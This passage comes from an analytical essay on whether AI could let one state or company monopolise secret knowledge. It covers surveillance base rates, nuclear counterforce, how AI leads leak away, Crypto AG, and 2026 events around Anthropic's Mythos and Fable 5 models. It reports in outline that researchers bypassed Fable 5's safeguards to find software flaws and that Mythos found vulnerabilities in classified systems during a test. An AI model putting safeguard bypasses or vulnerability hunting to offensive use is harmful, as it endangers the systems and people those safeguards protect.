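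Congress therefore stopped the programme before anyone found out whether it would work. DARPA had tested parts of it on invented records. Some of the research continued elsewhere, and in 2006 the *National Journal* reported that two components had moved to a research office at the NSA. The closest thing to a test came later, from the NSA's bulk collection of most Americans' phone records, which Snowden's leaks revealed. In 2014 an independent government board with access to the classified files reviewed that programme and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The records showed only who had called whom and when, so a system with more kinds of data might have done better.

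### Reading and combining at scale

AI has changed interpretation most, because it can read far more than people can. Suppose an agency intercepts a million hours of telephone calls. A linguist who listened for 1,700 hours a year would need almost 600 years to hear them all once. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the transcripts would run to some nine billion words. At an assumed price of a dollar per million words, a language model could read them for $9,000, plus the cost of transcription.

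Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the same point in a July 2026 speech, saying that AI will help analysts process information on a scale that no human workforce could (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). But the number of errors also grows with scale. CSIS contrasts a system that summarises ten years of a leader's speeches in ten minutes, which would be invaluable, with one that "hallucinates preparations for a coup", which could be very dangerous. If a model misreads one call in a thousand and each call lasts six minutes, it would misread 10,000 calls in the million hours.

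AI also makes it easier to combine sources. In 2020 researchers at Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public and leaked data, identified the Russian agents who had tried to poison the dissident Alexei Navalny by comparing leaked telephone data with flight records and Navalny's recollection of his travels. Each source alone matched many people. But suppose three unrelated clues each fit one person in a thousand. In a population of 100 million, each clue would fit 100,000 people, but all three together would probably fit no innocent person.

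Governments can use such data to identify one another's spies. After Israeli agents killed a Hamas commander in Dubai in 2010, the Emirati authorities needed up to a month to identify them from camera footage, travel documents and phone records. With facial recognition, CSIS argues, a security service could use a single photograph to trace an intelligence officer's movements and contacts over ten years. Cheap data has also ended the large agencies' monopoly on this kind of work, which Bellingcat did without satellites or informers.

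### Claude Mythos and the classified systems

Reading and combining help only with data that an actor already has. The most valuable secrets sit on closed systems, and in 2026 officials began to say that AI might help break into them. On 22 June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says that frontier models will transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies expected AI to shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, and urged business leaders to fix flaws faster and replace old systems. They gave no measurements and did not claim that any model could read a rival government's secrets.

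Warner made a much stronger claim on 11 June, when he told a Senate hearing that Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. Many people who repeated the remark online took it to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA.

In fact Warner was describing a test. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that Anthropic and intelligence agencies ran it together, according to an unnamed American official who spoke to the Associated Press. The official confirmed that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but said it had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist*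 had spread the quotation, wrote that reading it literally would be a mistake. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* quotes his view that the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

Nobody at the hearing could confirm or correct the claim. The Senate Banking Committee's page for the session, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology trade group and three from research institutes. Warner had made a similar claim in April, when he said that Mythos could "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems" (Semafor, *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’*). In his July speech, he called for mandatory testing of advanced models but did not repeat the claim.

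The safest reading of the evidence is that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some highly protected systems, with help from the people who run them. A foreign spy would lack that help and would also have to reach networks that are cut off from the internet, take useful material from them and escape notice for long enough to benefit. A government that finds its own flaws first can repair them, so the test that alarmed Warner may have made the systems harder to enter. The NSA evidently thinks such models matter, since its deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

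### A thousand plotters among a hundred million people

An actor that overcame all these obstacles and collected everything would still have to find the few facts that mattered. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 100 million are plotting an attack, and a computer examines everyone's records. It correctly flags 99 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everybody else. It finds 990 plotters, but it also flags almost 100,000 of the 99,999,000 innocent people, so about 99 of every hundred people it flags are innocent.

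The cause is the *base rate*, here the share of plotters in the population. Only one person in 100,000 is a plotter, so even a tiny error rate among the innocent produces far more false alarms than true ones. The table shows how much that error rate would have to fall.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number of false alarms | Plotters among those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100,000 | 1% |
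| 0.01% | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | about 100 | 91% |

If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, applying it to the people already flagged leaves 980 plotters and about 100 innocent people. But the mistakes are usually related. A chemist who studies explosives, or a journalist who phones militants, will look suspicious on both tests for the same reasons.

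Nobody could build a test that accurate today anyway. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas and Jim Harper argued that banks can train software to spot credit-card fraud because they see it constantly, whereas terrorist attacks are too rare and too different from one another to form a reliable pattern. They thought investigators would do better to start with a known suspect and follow the connections. Base rates also favor this approach, because plotters are much more common among a plotter's associates than in the whole population.

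For a lawful police force, 100,000 false alarms are a serious obstacle. A judge should not approve a search when there is only a 1 percent chance that the person is guilty, so police must investigate each case by other means. If each case takes ten working days, the whole list would occupy about 4,600 officers for a year, during which the real plotters could act. AI may reduce this work by doing some of the checking, but it can't supply evidence that doesn't exist.

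A ruler who doesn't mind hurting innocent people can detain everyone on the list. This would remove 99 percent of the plotters but also imprison one person in a thousand. According to leaked Chinese documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, something similar happened in Xinjiang, a region in western China. A police data system there flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "re-education" camps. So information far from perfect can be enough for repression, although ten plotters in the example would remain free, and mass arrests may create new ones.

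### Hiding, lying and changing course

Deception makes information less accurate. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents and fake radio traffic to persuade Germany that the main attack would come at Calais. More sensors make such deception harder, but they haven't ended it. Drones and satellites monitor the war in Ukraine so closely that CSIS expects future wars to take place in "conditions of near transparency". Yet in August 2024 Ukraine assembled thousands of troops near the border and surprised Russia by invading its Kursk region. Using AI to sort the data also gives opponents a new target, because they can plant material designed to mislead the software.

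Encryption limits coverage. A common modern cipher uses a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. A more capable AI might find a mistake in how someone has used a cipher, but nobody has publicly shown that AI can break a well-designed one. Agencies therefore try to read messages on the sender's or receiver's device, where they are not encrypted, or study who is talking to whom. Large quantum computers could break some of the methods now used to exchange keys, and an agency that had stored old messages could then read them. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published new methods intended to resist quantum computers.

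Some systems are hard to predict even with excellent data and exact knowledge of their rules. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow until they dominate the outcome. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would then add two days of useful forecast, and measuring it a thousand times as accurately would add only about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow even faster, and meteorologists have long put the limit of detailed forecasting at about two weeks.

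AI has improved weather forecasts without clearly moving that limit. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model described in *Nature* in 2024, beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures, over forecasts of up to 15 days. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington reported that another AI model could produce skilful forecasts more than 30 days ahead when they adjusted the starting conditions using the weather that followed. This suggests that the limit may be further off than people thought, but the method does not provide a usable 30-day forecast because it requires knowing the later weather.

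People are harder to predict than weather in one respect, because they respond to being watched. Osama bin Laden hid for years in a Pakistani compound without a telephone or internet connection, sending messages by courier, though CIA analysts eventually thought it odd that so large a house had neither. People with nothing to hide also change their behavior. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after Snowden's revelations. A ruler who watches everyone therefore learns how people behave when watched, which may differ from what they think.

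An opponent can also act at random. If a convoy commander chooses between two equally good roads by tossing a coin, an enemy who has studied all the commander's past decisions will still guess wrong half the time. To do better, the enemy must watch both roads or learn the result of the toss, which better sensors can help with but better prediction can't.

### How well machines predict people

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how well researchers could predict individual lives from a large amount of data. The data came from an American study that had followed 4,242 families since the birth of a child and had collected almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to the child's ninth year. The 160 teams received this data and the age-15 results for some of the families, then tried to predict six outcomes for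 the rest, including the child's school marks, eviction and the family's level of material hardship.

The organisers scored the predictions with a measure called *R²*:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. The best score was about 0.2 for school marks and for hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The most elaborate machine learning predicted only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four facts about each family.

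That result is now old, and it rests on data from only a few thousand families. In 2023 Danish and American researchers described life2vec, a model related to those behind chatbots, which they trained on official records of jobs, incomes and illnesses covering Denmark's population of about six million. In a sample where half the people died within four years, it predicted who would die with about 78 percent accuracy. Far fewer than half of all working-age people die in four years, so the low base rate would again lead to many false alarms.

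General-purpose models have made faster progress at forecasting public events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares the probabilities that models and people give to future events. It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. In October 2025, the difficulty-adjusted scores were 0.081 for a group of "superforecasters", people with an outstanding forecasting record, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time. If the trend continued, models would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

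So by 2026 the best systems were probably close to the best human forecasters on such questions, and may have passed them on some. The systems can also answer thousands of questions a day, which no panel of experts could do. But the best human forecasters are a long way from perfect. A score of 0.081 is roughly what someone would get by being 91 percent sure of every answer and wrong 9 percent of the time. The scores also cover only questions that somebody thought to ask. Before 7 October, Israeli officials had the attack plan but did not seriously ask whether Hamas would carry it out.

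### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Complete information matters most where missing a single thing could be fatal. A nuclear state deters attack by ensuring that enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, so it hides some on submarines and moves others around on trucks. A rival that could find them all and destroy them at once could threaten the state without fear of retaliation, so knowing where every weapon is would have enormous political value.

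Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that this is becoming easier. States have protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, as with concrete silos, and by concealing them. More accurate missiles undermine hardening, and better sensors and computers undermine concealment. Radar satellites can see through cloud, drones can stay over an area for many hours, and software can check the images as they arrive. They concluded that nuclear forces were becoming much more vulnerable than in the Cold War and warned against cutting arsenals further.

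Information about a moving target goes out of date quickly. A missile truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 220 square kilometres ten minutes after a satellite last saw it. After an hour the area is 36 times as large, although trucks mostly keep to roads, which makes the search easier. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, and in its survey afterwards the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed even one. An attacker today would have far more frequent images and need fewer people to examine them.

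Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radio waves and light beyond short distances, so navies mostly listen for them. AI could help to pick out a faint sound, or a slight disturbance in the water or the magnetic field, from the readings of many cheap sensors. Researchers at the Australian National University judged in 2020 that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s, despite improvements in concealment. Their estimate relies heavily on expert judgement about technologies that do not yet exist. Concealment can also catch up with detection. During the Cold War, the United States tracked noisy Soviet submarines for years with microphones on the seabed, until the Soviet Union learned of this, partly from an American spy, and built much quieter ones.

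In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe how AI could weaken deterrence by helping to locate submarines and mobile launchers, disrupting an enemy's command systems or improving missile defence. But they doubt that AI would let a leader attack with confidence, because the plan would have to work almost perfectly the first time, with no realistic rehearsal.

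A short calculation supports them. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and its rival has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and on average two or three would survive. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 percent, the chance of destroying them all is still only 61 percent. Raising that to 95 percent requires a 99.9 percent chance for each launcher. In reality the chances are linked, because an attacker that broke into the network controlling the launchers might find every one, and a single successful deception might hide a whole group.

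Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023). He argues that AI will help the side that hides at least as much as the side that seeks. A defender can use it to work out how the enemy's sensors and software identify targets, then design decoys, false signals and patterns of movement to mislead them. The attacker has to tell the real missile launchers from the fakes, and if it guesses wrong, it could lose several cities. Geist therefore expects that AI may make war more uncertain.

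Neither side's argument has been tested directly, and much of the relevant technology is secret. Lieber and Press are persuasive that sensors have improved faster than many governments assumed. Geist's case is strongest for a state that can afford good decoys and knows roughly how its enemy searches. Small and poor nuclear states have more to fear. If a country has only ten launchers, a rival with a 95 percent chance of destroying each one would have a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. In a crisis, a government convinced that war was coming anyway might accept the remaining 40 percent chance of nuclear retaliation.

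## Can one actor come to hold such knowledge alone?

A government that can find its rivals' missile launchers gains much less if those rivals can also find its own. The monopoly claim therefore depends on an imbalance, in which one actor gets near-perfect information well ahead of everyone else and then stops the others from catching up.

### Data, models and knowledge

An actor could try to monopolise the data, the models that interpret them, or the resulting knowledge. Data stay exclusive when only one party can collect them. For example, only a search company sees what its users type, and Chinese police can give a supplier footage that its competitors cannot film. A model is a file of trained parameters, so a thief who copies it and has enough computers can use it as well as its owner. Knowledge is often about something particular and can lose its value when that thing changes. Knowledge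 of a flaw in a bank's software, for example, loses its value once the bank repairs the flaw.

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. According to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026), Anthropic let about 200 organisations, including the US government, use Mythos before June 2026. They all had the same model, but an organisation that used it to check its own software learned about flaws that the others might never hear of. Similarly, British codebreakers could read Japan's main codes in 1921, but only the Americans had the telegram.

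A monopoly of models would lead to a monopoly of knowledge if the best model could draw conclusions from public data that no other model could draw, or could get its owner into systems that nobody else could enter.

### The case for a single winner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. This requires more than an information monopoly, because an actor may know things that nobody else knows and still be unable to dominate anyone. Bostrom thought that whether one project gained such an advantage depended heavily on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The first project would probably finish this transition before any other had started if it took days or weeks, but several projects would probably go through it together if it took decades.

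One argument for a single winner is that more users produce more data, more data improve the product, and a better product attracts more users. Google's search engine is the best-documented example. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. In a sample of 3.7 million different queries, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Microsoft's Bing. Search engines use clicks to improve their results, so Bing had little data for improving its results on rare queries. This loop can produce a single winner only if extra data keep improving the product, rivals have no other source of similar data, and customers care about the improvement.

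Computing power is also expensive, and few companies can supply it. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) finds bottlenecks and near-monopolies at every layer of the AI supply chain, and concludes that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure independent access to all the layers. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a "tail risk" that AI could concentrate the world economy if advanced systems continue to need heavy investment and proprietary knowledge. Carvalho adds that this depends on how easily and cheaply others can catch up with the best models. A single winner would have to control several bottlenecks at once. Nvidia, an American company, relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its most advanced chips, and TSMC can't make them without machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces.

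AI might widen a lead by doing AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its closest rival, and that reaching a certain level of AI makes research five times as fast. In the four months before the rival reaches that level, the leader makes progress that would have taken 20 months at the old pace. Both then move at the faster pace, so the leader stays four months ahead in time, but its lead in progress is five times as large as before.

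This argument depends on a large speed-up that slow experiments and chip production don't limit. For the lead to grow in calendar time as well, the leader must have an advantage that its rival would still lack at the same level of AI, such as more chips to run its automated researchers.

Finally, a leader that knows its rivals well can hold them back. If it reads their messages, it can find out which supplier they depend on, which engineers they can't replace or how their equipment works. Whoever wrote Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, knew in detail how Iran had arranged the centrifuges at its Natanz nuclear plant. The worm probably destroyed about 1,000 of them in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. A leader that relies on sabotage must therefore be able to repeat it whenever the rival recovers, even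 though the rival will be watching for further attacks after the first.

A single winner wouldn't need all four advantages. For example, a very large speed-up in research could make up for having no special data. But the winner would need to keep its methods and models to itself, which AI companies have found difficult.

### Why leads leak away

Each additional amount of data improves a language model less than the last, so a large lead in data gives a smaller advantage than its size suggests. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how a language model's prediction error falls as it trains on more text. They found that the part of the error due to limited text was proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of text. Ten times as much text cuts that part by about 47 percent. Another tenfold increase removes only a further 25 percent or so of the original amount, although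 it requires ten times as much new text as the first increase. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data would therefore be behind but could still compete.

The estimate is for ordinary text, and Google's rare queries suggest that unusual data may stay valuable for longer. Governments can also force a company to share its data, as in September 2025, when Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to give some of its search data to qualified competitors.

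Researchers spread methods by publishing them and by changing jobs. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on the transformer, which Google had published. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California law makes it hard for companies to stop staff from joining competitors, and those who leave remember which experiments failed even if they take no documents.

Rivals can also rediscover a method once they know that it works. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, which reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores on several mathematics tests, and published a paper describing its training.

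*Distillation* is a more direct form of copying, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets worked examples that would have cost far more to produce from scratch, without ever seeing the rival's parameters. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and a million tokens cost $15, all the answers would cost $480,000, a small fraction of what a frontier company spends on training a single model.

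A company can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or hiding a model's reasoning. It can prevent distillation altogether by not letting outsiders use the model, but then it earns nothing from selling access. A government that pays for its own model doesn't need that income, so it could keep the model to itself for longer.

Spies and dishonest employees can steal knowledge that companies refuse to sell. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with uploading more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese AI companies, one of which he had founded. The files described the data centres where Google trained its models. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding's company never became a serious rival to Google. A rival that stole a model's parameters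 would gain much more, since it could run the model immediately.

### How far behind the others are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. Using different methods, it had put the gap at about a year in November 2024 and three months in October 2025. Späth also finds that open models consistently catch up within months, and calls this the main reason second-tier states can still get advanced AI. He warns that this may not last, because companies are trying harder to protect their best models.

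The four-month figure is based on released models' test scores, so it understates the lead of a company that uses a model internally for half a year before releasing it. Developers may also train their models to do well on popular tests, which would make an open model look better than it is. But the leader's closest competitor is often another company with a closed model, and that company may be only weeks behind.

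Some simple arithmetic shows how an advantage in computing power translates into time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year, and that better methods cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these make training about 13.5 times as effective every year. If a follower uses the same methods but has *r* times less computing power than the leader, and both keep growing at this rate, its lag in months is

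12 × ln(r) / ln(13.5),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Follower's lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 10 times | 11 months |
| 100 times | 21 months |

If the leader also kept each new method secret for six months, every lag would grow by about two and a half months. The calculation assumes that nothing else affects a model's ability, and both growth rates are rough estimates from early 2025. Even so, it suggests that a large advantage in chips doesn't produce a very long lead while the field is moving quickly, and that a follower would need over 40 percent of the leader's computing power to stay within four months. Many developers of open models probably have much less, so they may be benefiting from distillation, or the tests may overstate their models' ability.

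### How short a lead would be enough?

The answer depends on what the leader wants to do with the knowledge. A high-frequency trader needs a lead of a few microseconds. Hughes needed his knowledge of Japan's negotiating limit for about a week, so even a four-month lead in codebreaking would have been more than enough.

A brief lead can also have lasting effects. Suppose only one state has a model that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and its rivals will have an equally good one in four months. In that time, the state could break into its rivals' networks and install hidden ways back in. The rivals' new models might then help them find these backdoors, but they would have to search everything, and the state would already have copied whatever it wanted. Its monopoly of knowledge could therefore outlast its monopoly of models, at least until the stolen information went out of date.

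Domination would take much longer. The leader would have to overcome its rivals' armed forces, including any nuclear weapons it had failed to find, or stop its rivals from using them. If AI made research five times as fast, the leader might produce 20 months' worth of designs in four months, but it would still have to build them, and factories, submarines and satellites often take years to build. So a lead of a few months would be enough only if research became extraordinarily fast and the decisive weapon was mostly software, or if the leader could use its lead to stop rivals from catching up. Nobody has shown that either is possible. Cyberattacks on an enemy's command systems are the most plausible way to try.

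### The secret owners of Crypto AG

The CIA and West German intelligence came closest to a monopoly of secrets through their hidden ownership of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, revealed the ownership in February 2020, relying mainly on a classified CIA history of the operation.

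The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in the 1950s to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved of. In 1970 the CIA and its German partner bought the company for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. American codebreakers then helped design the machines. Governments that bought the rigged machines sent messages that looked properly encrypted, but weaknesses in the encryption method let the two agencies read in seconds what might otherwise have taken them months. Most of the company's employees didn't know this.

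More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's equipment at some time between the 1950s and the 2000s. The files Miller saw list at least 62 of them, including Iran, Argentina, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The Germans sold their share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept control until the company sold off its assets in 2018. The United States therefore had access to at least some customers' messages for decades, though this access probably became less valuable as governments switched to software encryption.

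In the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers decoded came from the machines. During the 1978 Camp David peace talks, the NSA listened to the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. In 1982, the United States passed intelligence from Argentina's machines to Britain during the Falklands War. Americans could read 80 to 90 percent of Iran's messages during its war with Iraq; by the CIA history's estimate, the share would have been below 10 percent without the machines.

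The history of Crypto AG supports several parts of the case for a single winner. Customers trusted the company because other governments used it, which brought in more customers and more secrets. The agencies also used their control to hold back competition. When the engineer Mengia Caflisch designed a much stronger encryption method in the late 1970s, the company made only 50 machines with it before changing the design. The monopoly also continued after suspicions arose. Some governments kept buying the company's machines after the *Baltimore Sun* published a detailed account in 1995 of its links with the NSA.

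But the Soviet Union and China, the rivals that mattered most to Washington, never bought them, because they suspected the company's ties to the West. The Americans could learn something about both countries from what other governments wrote to them, but much less than they would have learned from the two countries' own messages. A monopoly of knowledge that depends on people choosing to take part will miss the most careful ones. The two owners also shared some of what they learned with allies, and a few other governments knew about the arrangement, so nobody had the knowledge alone.

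The knowledge also did not always give its holders control. Iran held 52 Americans hostage for 444 days from November 1979. Bobby Ray Inman, then director of the NSA, told Miller that he could answer President Carter's questions about Iranian reactions roughly 85 percent of the time. Knowing how the Iranian leaders felt about an offer did not make them accept it, and a military rescue attempt in April 1980 failed in the desert.

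The agencies also put their source at risk whenever they used it openly. After a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman at a Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan announced that Libya had sent orders to its East Berlin embassy a week before the attack. Iran, which used the same supplier as Libya, had reason to wonder how he knew. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know about the scheme, and held him for nine months until the Germans paid $1 million for his release.

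Someone trying to repeat the scheme today might offer foreign governments an AI assistant. If officials in a hundred countries used it to draft their cables and summarise their files, its owner would see more than Crypto AG's machines revealed, and could use a model to read it all. But those governments have an alternative that Crypto AG's customers lacked, which is to download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. That model might be a few months behind, which matters little for drafting cables. They would still have to trust that its developer had not hidden anything in it.

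### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. That four-year gap was about twelve times the present lag in open-weight models, but even with such a powerful weapon, the United States did not achieve domination. It had only about 13 bombs in 1947, which would not have stopped the huge Soviet army in Europe. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States still had the only atomic weapons. American leaders also had little wish to start another war to preserve their monopoly.

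Espionage shortened the United States' lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied much of the design for their first test in 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. American intelligence also overestimated the lead, and only weeks before the Soviet test it considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

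Control of uranium and the plants that process it gave the United States a physical means of slowing others down, much as control of advanced chips does now. But a trained AI model is far easier to copy than a bomb. Someone who stole the plans for a bomb still needed years to make the plutonium, whereas someone who stole a model could use it as soon as they had the chips to run it. More worrying, an AI model can help to design its successor, which a bomb could not do.

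### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

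Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order came without details of the security concern. The order was meant to reserve the technology for Americans, but the company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It then trained a filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5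 was back the next day. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the flaws were easy to find. Its test covered only the flaws in the report, and the company itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The episode is therefore weak evidence that rivals had caught up, but better evidence that a government can cut off foreign users of a model within hours, as long as the developer runs it on computers it controls. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Exclusivity also hurt the company, which lost paying customers and the help of some of its own engineers, and the order lasted only 18 days.

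The government can also gain an advantage more quietly, by seeing models before its rivals do. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so the arrangement now covered all five companies that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts as major American frontier laboratories. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the testing can take place in classified settings and that the companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to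 national security.

An agency that gets a model a month early can use it to look for flaws in its own systems, and could in principle do the same to other countries' systems. But the developer has the model first, and the testing scheme is voluntary. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that the centre lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

Officials don't always use their access quickly, either. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA, which protects American civilian networks, got full access to Mythos Preview only in June, about two months after Anthropic announced the model. CISA did not have clear instructions from the White House on how to use it. The NSA has a leading role in the testing scheme, but DiMolfetta reports that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies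 are taking part.

The government and the laboratories also don't behave as a single actor. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. Two lawsuits over the dispute were still unresolved in May 2026, when Anthropic had just renegotiated its testing agreement. In Carvalho's scenario, the leading companies become part of the security state, which would remove this division between government and laboratories.

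### The recorder behind the television

A leading company also has to protect itself from its own staff. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept private conversations. According to an FBI complaint described in Business Standard's *OpenAI employee arrested for planting hidden recording device in office*, OpenAI had found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The complaint alleges that he had spent about a month asking an AI tool about meeting rooms and their calendars. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own models had helped it trace the device, and that the company had no indication he had improperly taken model parameters, source code or customer data.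 He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer looks forward to defending the case, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

Senior officials first described the case as a threat to national security. But in November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* takes its title from the judge's remark when he released the engineer on a $1 million bond. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His trial is due to begin on 20 January.

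The case is therefore not evidence that any state has spied on OpenAI. If the allegations are true, an employee was able to record OpenAI executives with a device small enough to hide in his hand. A rival could learn from such recordings which methods had worked and what the company planned to build next, and so avoid months of failed experiments. The rival would still need the chips and engineers to build what OpenAI had planned.

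## Does a monopoly of knowledge lead to totalitarian rule?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority could gather the knowledge it would need to run a whole economy. He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipping agent knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is likely to break down. This knowledge changes daily and is lost when clerks add it up into statistics, so it never reaches a planning office. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without needing to know why.

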